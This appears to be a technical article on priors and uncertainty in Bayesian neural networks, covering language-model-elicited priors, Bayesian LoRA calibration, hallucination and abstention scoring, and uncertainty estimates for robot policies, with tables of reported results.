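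Gelada and Buckman call a prior generalisation-agnostic if it does not favour functions that generalise over functions that don't. They suspect that Gaussian weight priors are generalisation-agnostic. Training moves the weights only slightly from their random starting values, whether the labels are correct or corrupted, so the resulting weights are close together and a Gaussian assigns them similar density. On this view, Bayesian networks give sensible answers in practice only because their approximations miss the true posterior. Gelada and Buckman label this part of the argument pure speculation.

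Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov make the opposing case in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). They argue that the prior that matters is the one over functions, which the architecture shapes even when the prior over weights is vague. In an untrained convolutional network with random weights, they found that the outputs for two images of the same digit were more strongly correlated than the outputs for images of different digits. They also noted that a Gaussian process can fit random labels too, but gives them a much lower probability than sensible ones.

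Gelada and Buckman's argument is weak where it moves from weights to functions. The posterior probability of a label depends on the total prior probability of all the weight settings that produce it. If settings that generalise fill a thousand times the volume of those that don't, the odds are a thousand to one in their favour even when the prior density is the same everywhere. A small change in the weights also doesn't guarantee a similar prior density when there are many weights. With 270,000 weights, randomly changing each one by 1% of the prior's standard deviation typically lowers the density by a factor of several hundred thousand.

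The near-exact sampling of ResNet-20 by Izmailov and colleagues is a more direct test. A generalisation-agnostic prior would not have favoured any label for the test pictures, but HMC with an ordinary Gaussian prior classified most of them correctly. It also did better than most of the less compute-intensive approximations, when it should have done worse if the approximations were responsible for the generalisation. The strict form of the argument is therefore wrong for this network.

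The reply is much less convincing for unfamiliar inputs, because the same posterior performed disappointingly on heavily corrupted pictures and house numbers. The architecture evidently supplies useful knowledge about ordinary photographs, but that is little evidence that its uncertainty on other inputs is sound. Gelada and Buckman's demand for such evidence is reasonable.

### When details of the prior matter

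The prior hardly matters when there are few unknowns and a lot of data. If we measure one quantity 1,000 times with a noise variance of 1, a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and one with variance 100 give estimates that differ by about 0.1%.

Suppose we now measure 1,000 different quantities once each to estimate the sum of their squares, and the squares of the measurements add up to 2,000. The prior with variance 1 gives a posterior estimate of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 39. The prior with variance 100 gives 2,951, with a standard deviation of 99. Both posteriors are narrow, but they are incompatible. In *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, Bruinsma, Foong and Turner quote Persi Diaconis and David Freedman's 1986 conclusion that "in high-dimensional problems, arbitrary details of the prior really matter". Neural networks have far more than 1,000 unknowns, so the same concern applies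 to them.

Bruinsma and colleagues recommend treating a Bayesian analysis as a check on one's assumptions, and revising the prior when its consequences look wrong. That works in this example. Under the wider prior, the squares of the measurements should add up to about 101,000, so a total of 2,000 is strong evidence that the prior is wrong. It doesn't work for weights that the training data don't affect, because those data can't provide evidence against their prior.

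### The brittleness theorems

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, proved a much more extreme result. They consider any quantity that depends on the distribution of the data, such as the probability that a measurement exceeds some limit, and allow each distribution in the model to change by a small distance $\alpha$. One distance they use is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With $\alpha=0.001$ in total variation, no event's probability can change by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

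According to the theorem, if the data are precise enough, the posterior estimates from these slightly altered models cover the whole range that was possible under the original prior. This holds for every $\alpha$ above zero and for any number of observations. Two analysts with almost identical models could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

Suppose readings between 0 and 1 have four decimals, and no hypothesis gives any single value a probability above 0.001. After 1,000 readings, one of which was 0.4173, the odds favor hypothesis A over hypothesis B by $10^{20}$ to 1. Altering A so that it never produces 0.4173 changes it by at most 0.001 in total variation, but the observed data become impossible under A, and B gets all the posterior probability. More data give no protection, because one such reading is enough to rule A out.

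The construction needs outcomes that are individually improbable. Formally, the highest probability that any hypothesis gives to a small ball of outcomes must shrink to zero as the ball shrinks, and Owhadi and colleagues note that most parametric models satisfy this. Inference stays robust when there are only a few possible outcomes. In their example, a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads, and a coin drawn from it lands heads ten times in a row. The probability that it is the unfair coin is 0.91. If the fair coins in fact land tails 51% of the time, the true figure is 0.93, and an analyst who assumes they are fair and also miscounts the coins as 100 still gets 0.91.

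People who doubt a prior usually try a family of priors that share certain features. Owhadi and colleagues prove that this also fails when the family is defined by only finitely many features, such as the first ten moments of the distribution.

One objection is that the altered model depends on the data. Someone has to know that 0.4173 occurred before removing it from A, and a prior fixed in advance would exclude that value only by coincidence. The theorem describes the worst model in the neighbourhood and gives no reason to expect a typical one to behave that way.

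The definition of closeness is also open to dispute. Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians generally consider total variation too strict, but their theorem also covers the more lenient Prokhorov metric, which tolerates small shifts in the values. Bayes' rule uses the probability of each individual reading, which neither distance controls. If every likelihood had to stay within 1% of its original value, 1,000 readings could change the odds between A and B by a factor of at most about $5\times10^8$, too little to overturn a lead of $10^{20}$. The theorems are therefore a good reason to be careful about which model errors count as small, but weak evidence that any particular posterior is unreliable.

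The same paper gives a more practical warning that doesn't depend on a contrived model. An analyst who assumes a Gaussian will learn the correct mean and standard deviation from enough data, whatever the true distribution, but can still underestimate the chance of a value six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of 14 million. Owhadi and colleagues call that case almost perversely extreme, since even a moderate amount of data would reveal it. But a distribution may look Gaussian in the middle and still have much fatter tails than a Gaussian.

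### Priors over functions

A network's weights have no meaning of their own, so a designer can instead state a prior over functions and then look for a network that approximates it. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) uses a Gaussian process as the target because its kernel explicitly controls how smooth and variable the functions are. It fits the network to this target by repeating a four-step procedure.

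1. Choose a finite set of inputs, called the measurement set.
2. Draw 512 random functions from the untrained network and 512 from the Gaussian process, and compute their values at those inputs.
3. Measure the distance between the two collections of values.
4. Adjust the variances of the weights and the shape of the activation function to reduce that distance.

The distance treats both collections as Gaussian. At a single input, it is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. If both means are 0 and the standard deviations are 3 for the network's values and 1 for the target's, the distance is 4. With more inputs, a similar formula also compares the covariances.

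A function has a value at every possible input, but a computer can compare only finitely many of these values. A hundred points may be enough for a function of one input. With 16 inputs, taking ten values of each already gives $10^{16}$ combinations, and even a small photograph has thousands of inputs. The designer therefore has to sample the measurement set, and the prior between the sampled points depends on how the network happens to behave.

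In tests with 1 and 16 inputs, adjusting the activation function and the variances together gave a clearly better match than adjusting either alone. A network with one wide hidden layer did as well as or better than an earlier method that needed a deep network. Rochussen and Fortuin object that the target of function-space priors is usually a Gaussian process, so the neural network becomes a computationally demanding approximation to something simpler.

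For the stop sign, one could fill the measurement set with pairs of pictures, one with a sticker and one without, and require the same output for both. That would express the driver's knowledge for those pairs. But somebody would have to produce the pictures, and could then add them to the training set instead.

### Programs and simulators

A program that generates data can express knowledge that a kernel cannot. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum wrote such a program for handwritten characters in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). It chooses a number of strokes, builds each from smaller movements, sets how the strokes connect, and renders the result as a noisy image. Recognising a character means finding the strokes that probably produced it. The program's settings came from 30 alphabets. When matching a new character to one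 of 20 candidates, with one example of each, it erred 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people.

A program of this kind represents an object separately from accidental changes to it. Suppose an image shows a known two-stroke letter with an extra mark. The mark could be a speck, which the program produces with a probability of, say, 0.02, or a third stroke of an unknown letter, with a probability of 0.001. If both explanations fit the pixels equally well, the known letter is favoured by 20 to 1. The driver reasons about the sticker in much the same way. To do this for road scenes, someone would have to write a program that generates signs, stickers, dirt, shadows and weather, and then find a practical way to infer from an image what produced it.

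In engineering, such programs often exist already as simulators. Treven and colleagues use them as priors in a method called SIMPEL. For a pendulum, the simulator follows the textbook equation

$$\ddot\varphi=\frac{mgl\sin\varphi+C_m u}{I},$$

in which $\varphi$ is the angle, $u$ is the motor input and the other symbols are physical constants. The engineer gives a plausible range for the mass $m$, the length $l$, the motor constant $C_m$ and the moment of inertia $I$. To draw a function from the prior, the method draws these values at random, runs the simulator and adds a draw from a Gaussian process, which stands for friction, air resistance and anything else the equation omits. As before, this happens only at sampled inputs.

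Leaving out the Gaussian process made predictions worse for the pendulum once there was plenty of data. It made little difference on simulated cells, greenhouses and racing cars, apparently because varying the simulator's constants already accounted for the mismatch between the simulator and the system it modeled.

Treven and colleagues also taught a radio-controlled car to park in reverse while drifting. Their simple simulator ignores how tyres slide, but with it the car needed only about half as many trials as with a method that used no simulator. By the tenth trial, the car parked almost perfectly with the simulator's help, but without it the car was still driving away from the target.

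Simulator priors also narrowed the model's uncertainty in regions without data. This is justified if the simulator and the assumed gap are right, but it carries the risk already seen with the periodic kernel. If the engineer sets the expected gap too small, the model will be confidently wrong under conditions the simulator does not cover.

### Learning the prior from related tasks

When there is no simulator, a prior can be learned from many data sets similar to the one of interest. Rochussen and Fortuin's model for this, the Bayesian neural network process, has a Gaussian prior over the weights, with trainable means and covariances, and small inference networks that compute the posterior. For each data point and each layer, an inference network outputs an invented target value and noise level for every unit, which turns each layer into a linear regression with an exact posterior. For example,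 if a weight has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and one data point supplies an input of 2, a target of 3 and a noise variance of 1, the posterior variance is $1/(1+2^2)=0.2$ and the mean is $0.2\times2\times3=1.2$.

Training adjusts the prior and the inference networks together, over many data sets, to predict held-out points well and keep the posterior accurate. Functions drawn from the learned priors looked almost the same as the sawtooth waves, step functions and artificial heart signals in the training sets. A version trained on MNIST produced many recognisable digits. A Gaussian over weights can therefore encode detailed knowledge about functions if its means and covariances are not the default ones. These results are the best answer so far to Gelada and Buckman's doubt about whether good weight priors exist, although they also support the pair's complaint about commonly used priors.

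Rochussen and Fortuin tested whether a good prior makes the choice of inference method unimportant, as it should if poor priors were the only problem. They used three kinds of synthetic function and rainfall around Switzerland, where the test tasks contained no observations from inside the country. They compared six methods, including HMC, mean-field variational inference and SWAG, on 16 test data sets for each kind of task. For rainfall, they replaced HMC and a related sampler with versions that use small random batches. The learned prior almost always improved predictions, but considerable differences between the methods remained, so they conclude that a good prior does not remove the need for accurate inference. The size of those differences should be interpreted with some caution, because the prior was trained together with one of the six methods and may suit that method best.

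A learned prior can also overfit when there are few related data sets. Rochussen and Fortuin trained models to predict the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, using data from males and females, then tested them on infants. The best model learned 80% of its prior and kept the default for the rest, while the fully trainable version overfitted. In a second problem, with ten training sets of gene measurements, the best model learned 50% of its prior.

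A learned prior covers only the kinds of variation that appear in the related tasks. For the stop sign, those tasks would have to include objects with things stuck to them. Rochussen and Fortuin also say that the problem remains unsolved when there is only one data set, which is the usual case.

### Asking a language model

Language models have learned from a great deal of written knowledge, and several groups have used them to supply priors. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) described two regressions to three models, one for heart disease and one for concrete strength. They asked each model for two Gaussian priors on every coefficient, one moderately informative and one weakly informative.

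The moderately informative priors from the language models had the right direction for every effect, such as a higher risk of heart disease for men and weaker concrete with more water. Riegler and colleagues judged the widths by the KL divergence between each prior and the estimate from the data alone. This measure heavily penalises misplaced confidence. If the data put a coefficient at 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a prior centred on 0.5 scores 13.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives averages over the coefficients, and lower is better.

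| Language model | Heart disease, moderate | Heart disease, weak | Concrete, moderate | Concrete, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 2.15 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.04 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT | 2.38 | 4.19 | 22.50 | 3.73 |

For heart disease, all three language models assigned more confidence to their moderate priors than to their weak ones. Riegler and colleagues stress that the moderate priors were often worse, and the table shows this in three of the six pairs. One of those three results depends on a single coefficient, the effect of sex, for which Gemini's moderate prior scored 18.0. Without it, Gemini's moderate priors for heart disease were slightly better than its weak ones. The evidence is stronger for unreliable widths than for a consistent bias towards overconfidence.

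None of the priors improved predictions significantly. Riegler and colleagues had expected this, because both data sets were large enough to outweigh any reasonable prior. They contrast their result with that of AutoElicit, a method by Alexander Capstick, Rahul Krishnan and Payam Barnaghi, which improved predictions of urinary tract infections in people with dementia. AutoElicit puts the same question to a language model in many wordings and combines the answers into one prior.

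### Asking for whole models

Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, asks a language model to write the entire statistical model. The user describes a problem in plain words, and the language model writes about a thousand candidate programs in Stan, a language for Bayesian models. Each program $m$ produces its own posterior for the answer $z$, and the method averages them with weights proportional to how well each program predicted the data $x$:

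$$p(z\mid x)\approx\sum_m w_m\,p(z\mid x,m),\qquad w_m\propto p(x\mid m).$$

The language model acts as the prior, since it determines which programs appear and how often. Domke invented new problems so that the language model could not have memorised the answers. In one, a user has recorded rain on 8 of 22 days, including the last three, and wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow. Some programs treated the days as independent and gave answers near 36%. Others noticed that wet and dry days come in runs. A plain average of all programs gave 57%, and the weighted average gave 79%. That is a sensible answer, because in the listed data the weather matched the previous day's on 17 of 21 occasions. (Domke gives 14 of 21, which doesn't match the list.)

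One program dominated the weighted average in the rain problem, and one received essentially all the weight in a problem about opinion polls. When this happens, disagreement between programs no longer contributes to the uncertainty, and the result depends on whether the language model happened to write a good program. The share of programs that ran also fell on harder problems, from about 94% for the rain problem to 56% for the polls and only around 1% for estimating the density of gold along a rod.

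### A controlled audit

Elicited priors are hard to test fairly because the test problems may suit the prior by design and the language model may have seen the data. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, addressed both difficulties for small linear regressions. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a mean and standard deviation for each coefficient. They compared these priors with the best of several standard priors centred on zero, using the same 100 random splits of the data for every method.

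A prior with the wrong centre can still help when data are scarce. In the simplest case, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, prior variance $\tau^2$ and a centre that is off by $\delta$, the prior beats having none as long as

$$n(\delta^2-2\tau^2)\le\sigma^2.$$

With $\sigma^2=1$, $\tau^2=0.1$ and $\delta=0.5$, the prior helps for up to 20 training examples and does harm after that. With the same variances, a prior whose centre is off by less than about 0.45 helps at any sample size.

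The next table gives the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) with 20 training examples. The New York prior came from Gemini, and the others came from Claude.

| Data | Best prior centred on zero | Language-model prior |
|---|---|---|
| California housing, constructed coefficients | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| New York house sales | 1.074 | 1.011 |
| California housing, real | 1.726 | 2.162 |

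The New York result is the most convincing, because the sales took place in May and June 2026, after the language model's training data ended. The model's prior lowered the error by 5.8%, but the advantage had disappeared by 100 examples. On the real California data, the prior did worse overall because of a few extreme test points. Among test points within the range of the training data, it had the lowest error, at 0.686 against 0.705.

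Zou and Liu ran several controls to find out where the benefit came from. When they replaced the feature names with "feature_1" and so on, Claude returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient. When they attached the New York descriptions to the wrong columns, the answers followed the descriptions in all 20 trials, and the resulting prior made predictions worse. They also constructed three problems from formulas that the prompts did not mention, such as the pressure drop in a pipe. Gemini gave the correct sign to every relevant coefficient and exactly zero to every irrelevant one, but its magnitudes were inaccurate. Together, these tests are good evidence that the priors contain some real knowledge, mostly about the signs of coefficients, and not only memorised data.

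### Repeated answers share their errors

Zou and Liu found that the average of 20 answers from language models was no more accurate than a single answer. Averaging removes random errors, but the errors of different answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, whether the answers came from the same model, another company's model or a reworded question. Averaging over many wordings, as AutoElicit does, did not help either.

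Much of the shared error arises because the language models reported the effect of each feature alone, whereas a regression coefficient is the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. For example, houses with more rooms tend to have higher prices because they are larger, but among houses of equal size, an extra room may add little to the price.

Treating such answers as independent evidence creates false certainty. If each of 20 answers has a standard deviation of 0.3, pooling them as independent lowers the standard deviation to 0.067, but it does not reduce an error of 0.25 that they all share. An ensemble of networks has the same weakness when they all continue a curve in the same wrong direction.

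The models' stated uncertainty was also unreliable. Depending on the problem, their 95% intervals contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients. To address this, Zou and Liu kept the elicited mean but used the data to set how tightly the prior concentrates around it. In a test with random coefficients, where any elicited mean must be wrong, this cut the damage to about a quarter of its previous level.

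For abstention, posterior intervals matter more than accuracy. With 20 examples, nominal 90% intervals from the plain prior with mean 0 and variance 1 contained 89% to 94% of the coefficients. Intervals from the elicited prior contained 60% to 81%, and this fell to 33% to 71% when the width was set from the data. Coverage fell much less for prediction intervals, but a system that relied on the coefficient intervals would be too confident even where its predictions had improved.

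Zou and Liu also tested Gemini's priors on 18 further problems, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The priors clearly reduced the error on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%, and raised it on four, by 8.8% to 57%. A mixture of the elicited prior and a standard one, weighted by how well each fitted the data, stayed within 7.5% of the better of the two on every problem. The mixture is therefore a reasonable safeguard for regressions like these, which had 4 to 10 named features and at most 150 training examples.

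### Preferences without evidence

An elicited prior may also differ from the preferences implicit in a language model's own answers. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) measured those preferences with a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. Small Gemma and Llama models were given strings of random letters and asked for the shift. No shift was more plausible than any other, so a neutral model would have given all 26 the same probability. Instead, each model favored some shifts over others, and the pattern differed between models.

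The cipher results show that when a language model has no evidence, the probabilities it assigns to its answers do not always reflect a neutral prior. Claude did give neutral answers about unnamed features, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so their results do not conflict. Still, a neutral prior that a model writes out on request is weak evidence that its other judgements are neutral.

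### From coefficients to pictures

Extending these methods to image classifiers is difficult because the elicited priors depend on quantities that can be described in words. A language model can provide useful information about how floor area affects price, but nobody can describe an individual ResNet weight to it. Learned priors avoid this problem, but the computation in Rochussen and Fortuin's method scales poorly with network width. Simulators work well for cars and pendulums because engineers can write down their physics.

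There is also little evidence about performance on unfamiliar inputs. Riegler and colleagues leave to future work tests on data that differ systematically from the training data, and Zou and Liu drew their training and test examples from the same data sets.

A language model can generate the sentence "a sticker does not change the meaning of a stop sign." But a designer can't turn that sentence into a prior over functions of pixels without a way to tell which pictures show a stop sign with a sticker on it, which is the recognition problem the prior was supposed to help solve.

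## Language models and agents

A stop sign with a sticker on it is a new kind of input for an image classifier if its training set contained no such pictures. A large language model's training text, however, is so extensive that it almost certainly includes descriptions of defaced signs. Many of the assumptions behind earlier methods no longer hold for such a model, but it still makes confident errors, and a system built on it still needs a way to abstain.

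### Unfamiliar to what?

Plaut points out in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that companies do not release the training data of most language models, so outsiders cannot check whether a question is unfamiliar by comparing it with that data. The comparison is also ambiguous because these models train in stages. A question may be unlike any of the fine-tuning examples but common in the web text used in the first stage. Plaut therefore treats uncertainty as a stand-in for unfamiliarity.

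More training data doesn't remove every gap. In Plaut's example, a robot learns to make coffee on surfaces that hold only mugs and ingredients, then encounters one with a vase on it. Its training doesn't establish whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. The robot is in the same position as the classifier with the giraffe, and if vases were added to the training set, the same problem would arise with some other object.

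Disagreement is harder to measure in free text because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital five times and answers "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "Canberra, of course", "The capital is Canberra" and "Sydney". The entropy of these answers is 2.32 bits if they are treated as five different strings, but 0.72 bits if the four that mean Canberra are grouped together. Kuhn and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2023. However, the samples all come from one set of weights, so their spread is not epistemic uncertainty in the earlier sense. Answers can also vary because many are correct, as when a model is asked to name any fruit.

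The third difficulty is size, since the computational demands described earlier make it hard to use a posterior over billions of weights. Researchers therefore keep most of the network fixed and put a posterior over a small set of added weights.

### A posterior over the adapter

The addition is usually a *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA. Fine-tuning leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ of a layer unchanged and learns two thin matrices whose product corrects it:

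$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With rank $r=8$, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536. A Bayesian adapter has a distribution over $B$ and $A$, and each sample from that distribution gives a slightly different language model.

*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the main ways to get such samples. One way is to train ten adapters separately and average their predictions. Laplace LoRA applies the Laplace approximation to a finished adapter. BLoB learns the mean and variance of one of the adapter's two thin matrices during fine-tuning. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) shrinks the posterior further, to $r$ numbers per layer, each with a mean and a variance. At rank 8 that adds 16 parameters per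 layer, compared with tens of thousands for BLoB.

These savings limit what the uncertainty can cover. Every sample has the same $W_0$, so the samples can differ in how they adapt the model to the new task, but not in what it learned from its original training. If $W_0$ encodes a false medical claim that the fine-tuning data don't address, all the samples will probably reproduce it. The last-layer approximation had the same weakness with image features.

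Di Sipio (2025), in *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering*, tested abstention with a small version of this approach. The model was BERT-base, a 2018 language model, with adapters in its last two layers. It answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, with the options cut from five to three. The paper's introduction describes a posterior over the adapters, but the method section places it only on the final classification layer. Di Sipio drew about 30 samples per question and let the model decline to answer when its confidence was low. As the model declined more questions, its accuracy on the rest rose, and the Laplace version stayed slightly more accurate than the ordinary one throughout. Both were already well calibrated. Di Sipio calls the effect modest and the purpose educational, and the gain is too small to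 show that the posterior was worth adding.

### Calibration after fine-tuning

Larger studies report much bigger improvements, partly because fine-tuning a large model on a small data set makes it badly overconfident. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) learns a distribution over a 9-by-9 matrix for each of the adapter's thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. Each sample passes through a learned transformation, which allows non-Gaussian distributions, and is then expanded to the full size of $B$ or $A$. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as for an ordinary adapter. Predictions take 1.5 times as long with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four.

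The new method was tested with Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, fine-tuned on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The headline result is an 84% reduction in expected calibration error, from 30.8 to 4.9 percentage points, on a small set of pronoun puzzles. On the same puzzles, temperature scaling reduced the error to 12.8 and Laplace LoRA reduced it to 7.8. On a set of hard science questions, temperature scaling did better than the new method, with an error of 4.6 against 9.2.

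The test under distribution shift is more relevant to robustness. The researchers fine-tuned the model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on other subjects. The last four columns give the calibration error in percentage points.

| Test questions | Accuracy, Bayesian-LoRA | Ordinary adapter | Temperature scaling | Laplace LoRA | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
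| OpenBookQA | 81.6% | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Hard science questions | 69.5% | 22.2 | 9.4 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Computer science | 46.3% | 34.2 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| Engineering | 37.5% | 38.4 | 16.1 | 12.8 | 20.4 |
| Law | 37.9% | 35.2 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 16.5 |
| Health | 50.6% | 34.2 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

Averaged over the last four subjects, the error falls from 35.5 points with the ordinary adapter to 15.2 with Bayesian-LoRA. Temperature scaling lowers it to 18.2, achieving about 85% of that reduction, though its results varied a lot between runs. An error of 11 to 20 points is still large for a system that applies Chow's rule, because a stated confidence of 95% could be far from the actual accuracy.

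The advantage carried over to newer and larger models. On competition mathematics, Bayesian-LoRA reduced the calibration error of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 12.2 to 5.8 and that of a 30-billion-parameter one from 9.0 to 6.3, without loss of accuracy. Lin and colleagues argue that better calibration would help models decide when not to answer, but their main results measure calibration, not the error rate among answered questions. Better calibration may not lower that error rate, because a calibrated model can still fail to give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

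### Detecting unfamiliar text

The choice of prior again matters for detection. An adapter's prior is usually a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ for every entry of $B$ and $A$, and designers tune $\sigma$ after seeing how the fine-tuned model performs. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) estimate $\sigma$ before any fine-tuning. They show that, apart from the fixed factor $\alpha/r$, the prior affects the model's outputs to a good approximation only through $\theta=r\sigma^4$, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. A rank-4 adapter with $\sigma=0.1$ and a rank-16 adapter with $\sigma=0.071$ therefore imply the same spread of predictions.

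The estimate of $\theta$ comes from the errors of the original model on the new task. One unknown correction $BA$ lies behind all the new labels. If that correction is large, two examples that respond to the weights in similar ways should have errors in the same direction. In symbols, for the errors $e_n$ and $e_m$ of two different examples with gradients $g_n$ and $g_m$,

$$\mathbb{E}[e_n e_m]\approx\theta\,\langle g_n,g_m\rangle,$$

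and a least-squares fit over all pairs gives $\theta$. Label noise doesn't bias the fit, because it is independent between examples.

This prior gave better probabilities on RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, than the usual ways of choosing $\sigma$. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues claim only that the results were competitive for detecting unfamiliar text.

It is also unclear how much of the detection comes from Bayesian inference. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) compared ordinary adapters, adapters that train only a small matrix between two fixed projections, and Bayesian versions of both. Ordinary adapters often had near-zero predictive entropy, even on unfamiliar text. The best detector combined a posterior with the fixed projections, and the paper credits both. The projections helped through the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, which needs no posterior. A Bayesian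 version of the ordinary adapter had higher entropy but still separated familiar from unfamiliar text poorly, so raising uncertainty on all text is not enough for detection.

Each of these papers uses its own models, data and baselines. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) is an attempt to fix this for models that handle both images and text, with shared code for inserting the adapters, running the tests and measuring the computation.

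### The probabilities of a single model

A language model with one set of weights already outputs a probability for every possible next word. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions to see whether these probabilities are a usable measure of confidence. Each model had to answer with a letter, and the researchers took the probability of the most likely letter as its confidence.

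How well a language model's probabilities match its accuracy depends on its stage of training. *Base models*, which have only learned to predict text, are well calibrated, as Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022, and their calibration improves with capability. Models fine-tuned for conversation are poorly calibrated, and in Plaut's tests the more capable ones were no better calibrated. In both groups, however, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities, and this correlation was stronger in more capable models.

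Both findings can hold at once. If a model reports 90% whenever it is right and 80% whenever it is wrong, its probabilities are misleading, but discarding answers below a threshold of 85% would remove all its errors. In Plaut's interpretation, conversational fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. A designer can often recover that information by using labelled examples to choose the threshold, at least for questions like those examples. Plaut acknowledges that multiple-choice questions are the easy case because they don't require comparing free-text answers.

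### Why tests can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) offers an explanation for confident errors. Part of it concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about a fifth of them wrong. A model could avoid those errors by declining to answer, and the rest of the explanation covers why models don't do so.

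Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining scores zero. Under Chow's rule, the confidence threshold for answering is zero because errors and abstentions receive the same score. Developers who choose models by these scores therefore favor models that guess.

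Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the test instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. With a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score of an answer is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. At $t=0.75$ an error costs three points, and a model gains by answering only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

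Figures that OpenAI published with the paper show how much the scoring rule matters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, but if a correct answer earned one point and an error lost one, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. The newer model abstained much more often but was still unreliable, with errors on 54% of the questions it answered. Both models date from 2025, and neither has an explicit posterior over its weights.

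### Robots that follow instructions

An agent takes actions as well as answering questions, and its errors may be hard to undo. *Vision–language–action policies* are networks that receive camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) studied one called SmolVLA on simulated household tasks. The usual way to estimate its epistemic uncertainty is to train a second policy and measure how much the two policies' movements differ.

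Keller and colleagues' less computationally demanding method uses the Gaussian process variance formula from the earlier proofs, which needs only the training inputs. The method takes the features that the policy computes for each training demonstration, applies a squared-exponential kernel and calculates how far a new situation is from all of them. Strictly, this is a distance-based detector in Bayesian form, since the Gaussian process never models the robot's actions. Like similar detectors for images, it depends on features that separate unfamiliar situations from familiar ones.

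The study tested two versions, one using the features of the images and instruction and one using the features just before the output. The first column of results is the rank correlation between certainty and success across ten tasks. The second is the success rate after 15 rounds of each method choosing new demonstrations to learn from. The last is the AUROC for predicting failures among different starting positions of the same task.

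| Method | Correlation with success | Final success rate | Extra minutes per round | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies, difference in movement | 0.75 | 61.9% | 43.8 | 0.55 |
| Two policies, Gaussian approximation | 0.66 | 64.4% | 44.6 | 0.54 |
| Variance, image and instruction features | 0.77 | 65.7% | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| Variance, output features | 0.75 | 61.8% | 12.0 | 0.61 |
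| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.82 | – | – | – |

Choosing demonstrations at random led to a success rate of 54.7%, so all four uncertainty scores helped. Using one policy worked as well as using two. With three runs per method, the differences among the four scores are too small to rank them.

In the last row, a plain count of each task's demonstrations predicted success at least as well as any uncertainty score. At the start, the policy had seen three of the ten tasks and almost always failed the other seven, so a score could predict success just by separating new tasks from familiar ones. Within a task, all the scores predicted success only about as well as guessing. This was partly due to chance. After ten rounds of training, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting position, which no score could predict.

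Keller and colleagues therefore also altered the inputs deliberately. When they reworded an instruction heavily, a variance score for the instruction alone detected the change perfectly, while the scores for the cameras and the robot's position stayed at 0.50. An operator can therefore use separate scores to identify which input is strange. But rewording an instruction doesn't change the required movements, and the policy may still carry them out correctly, so stopping the robot each time would cause needless interruptions.

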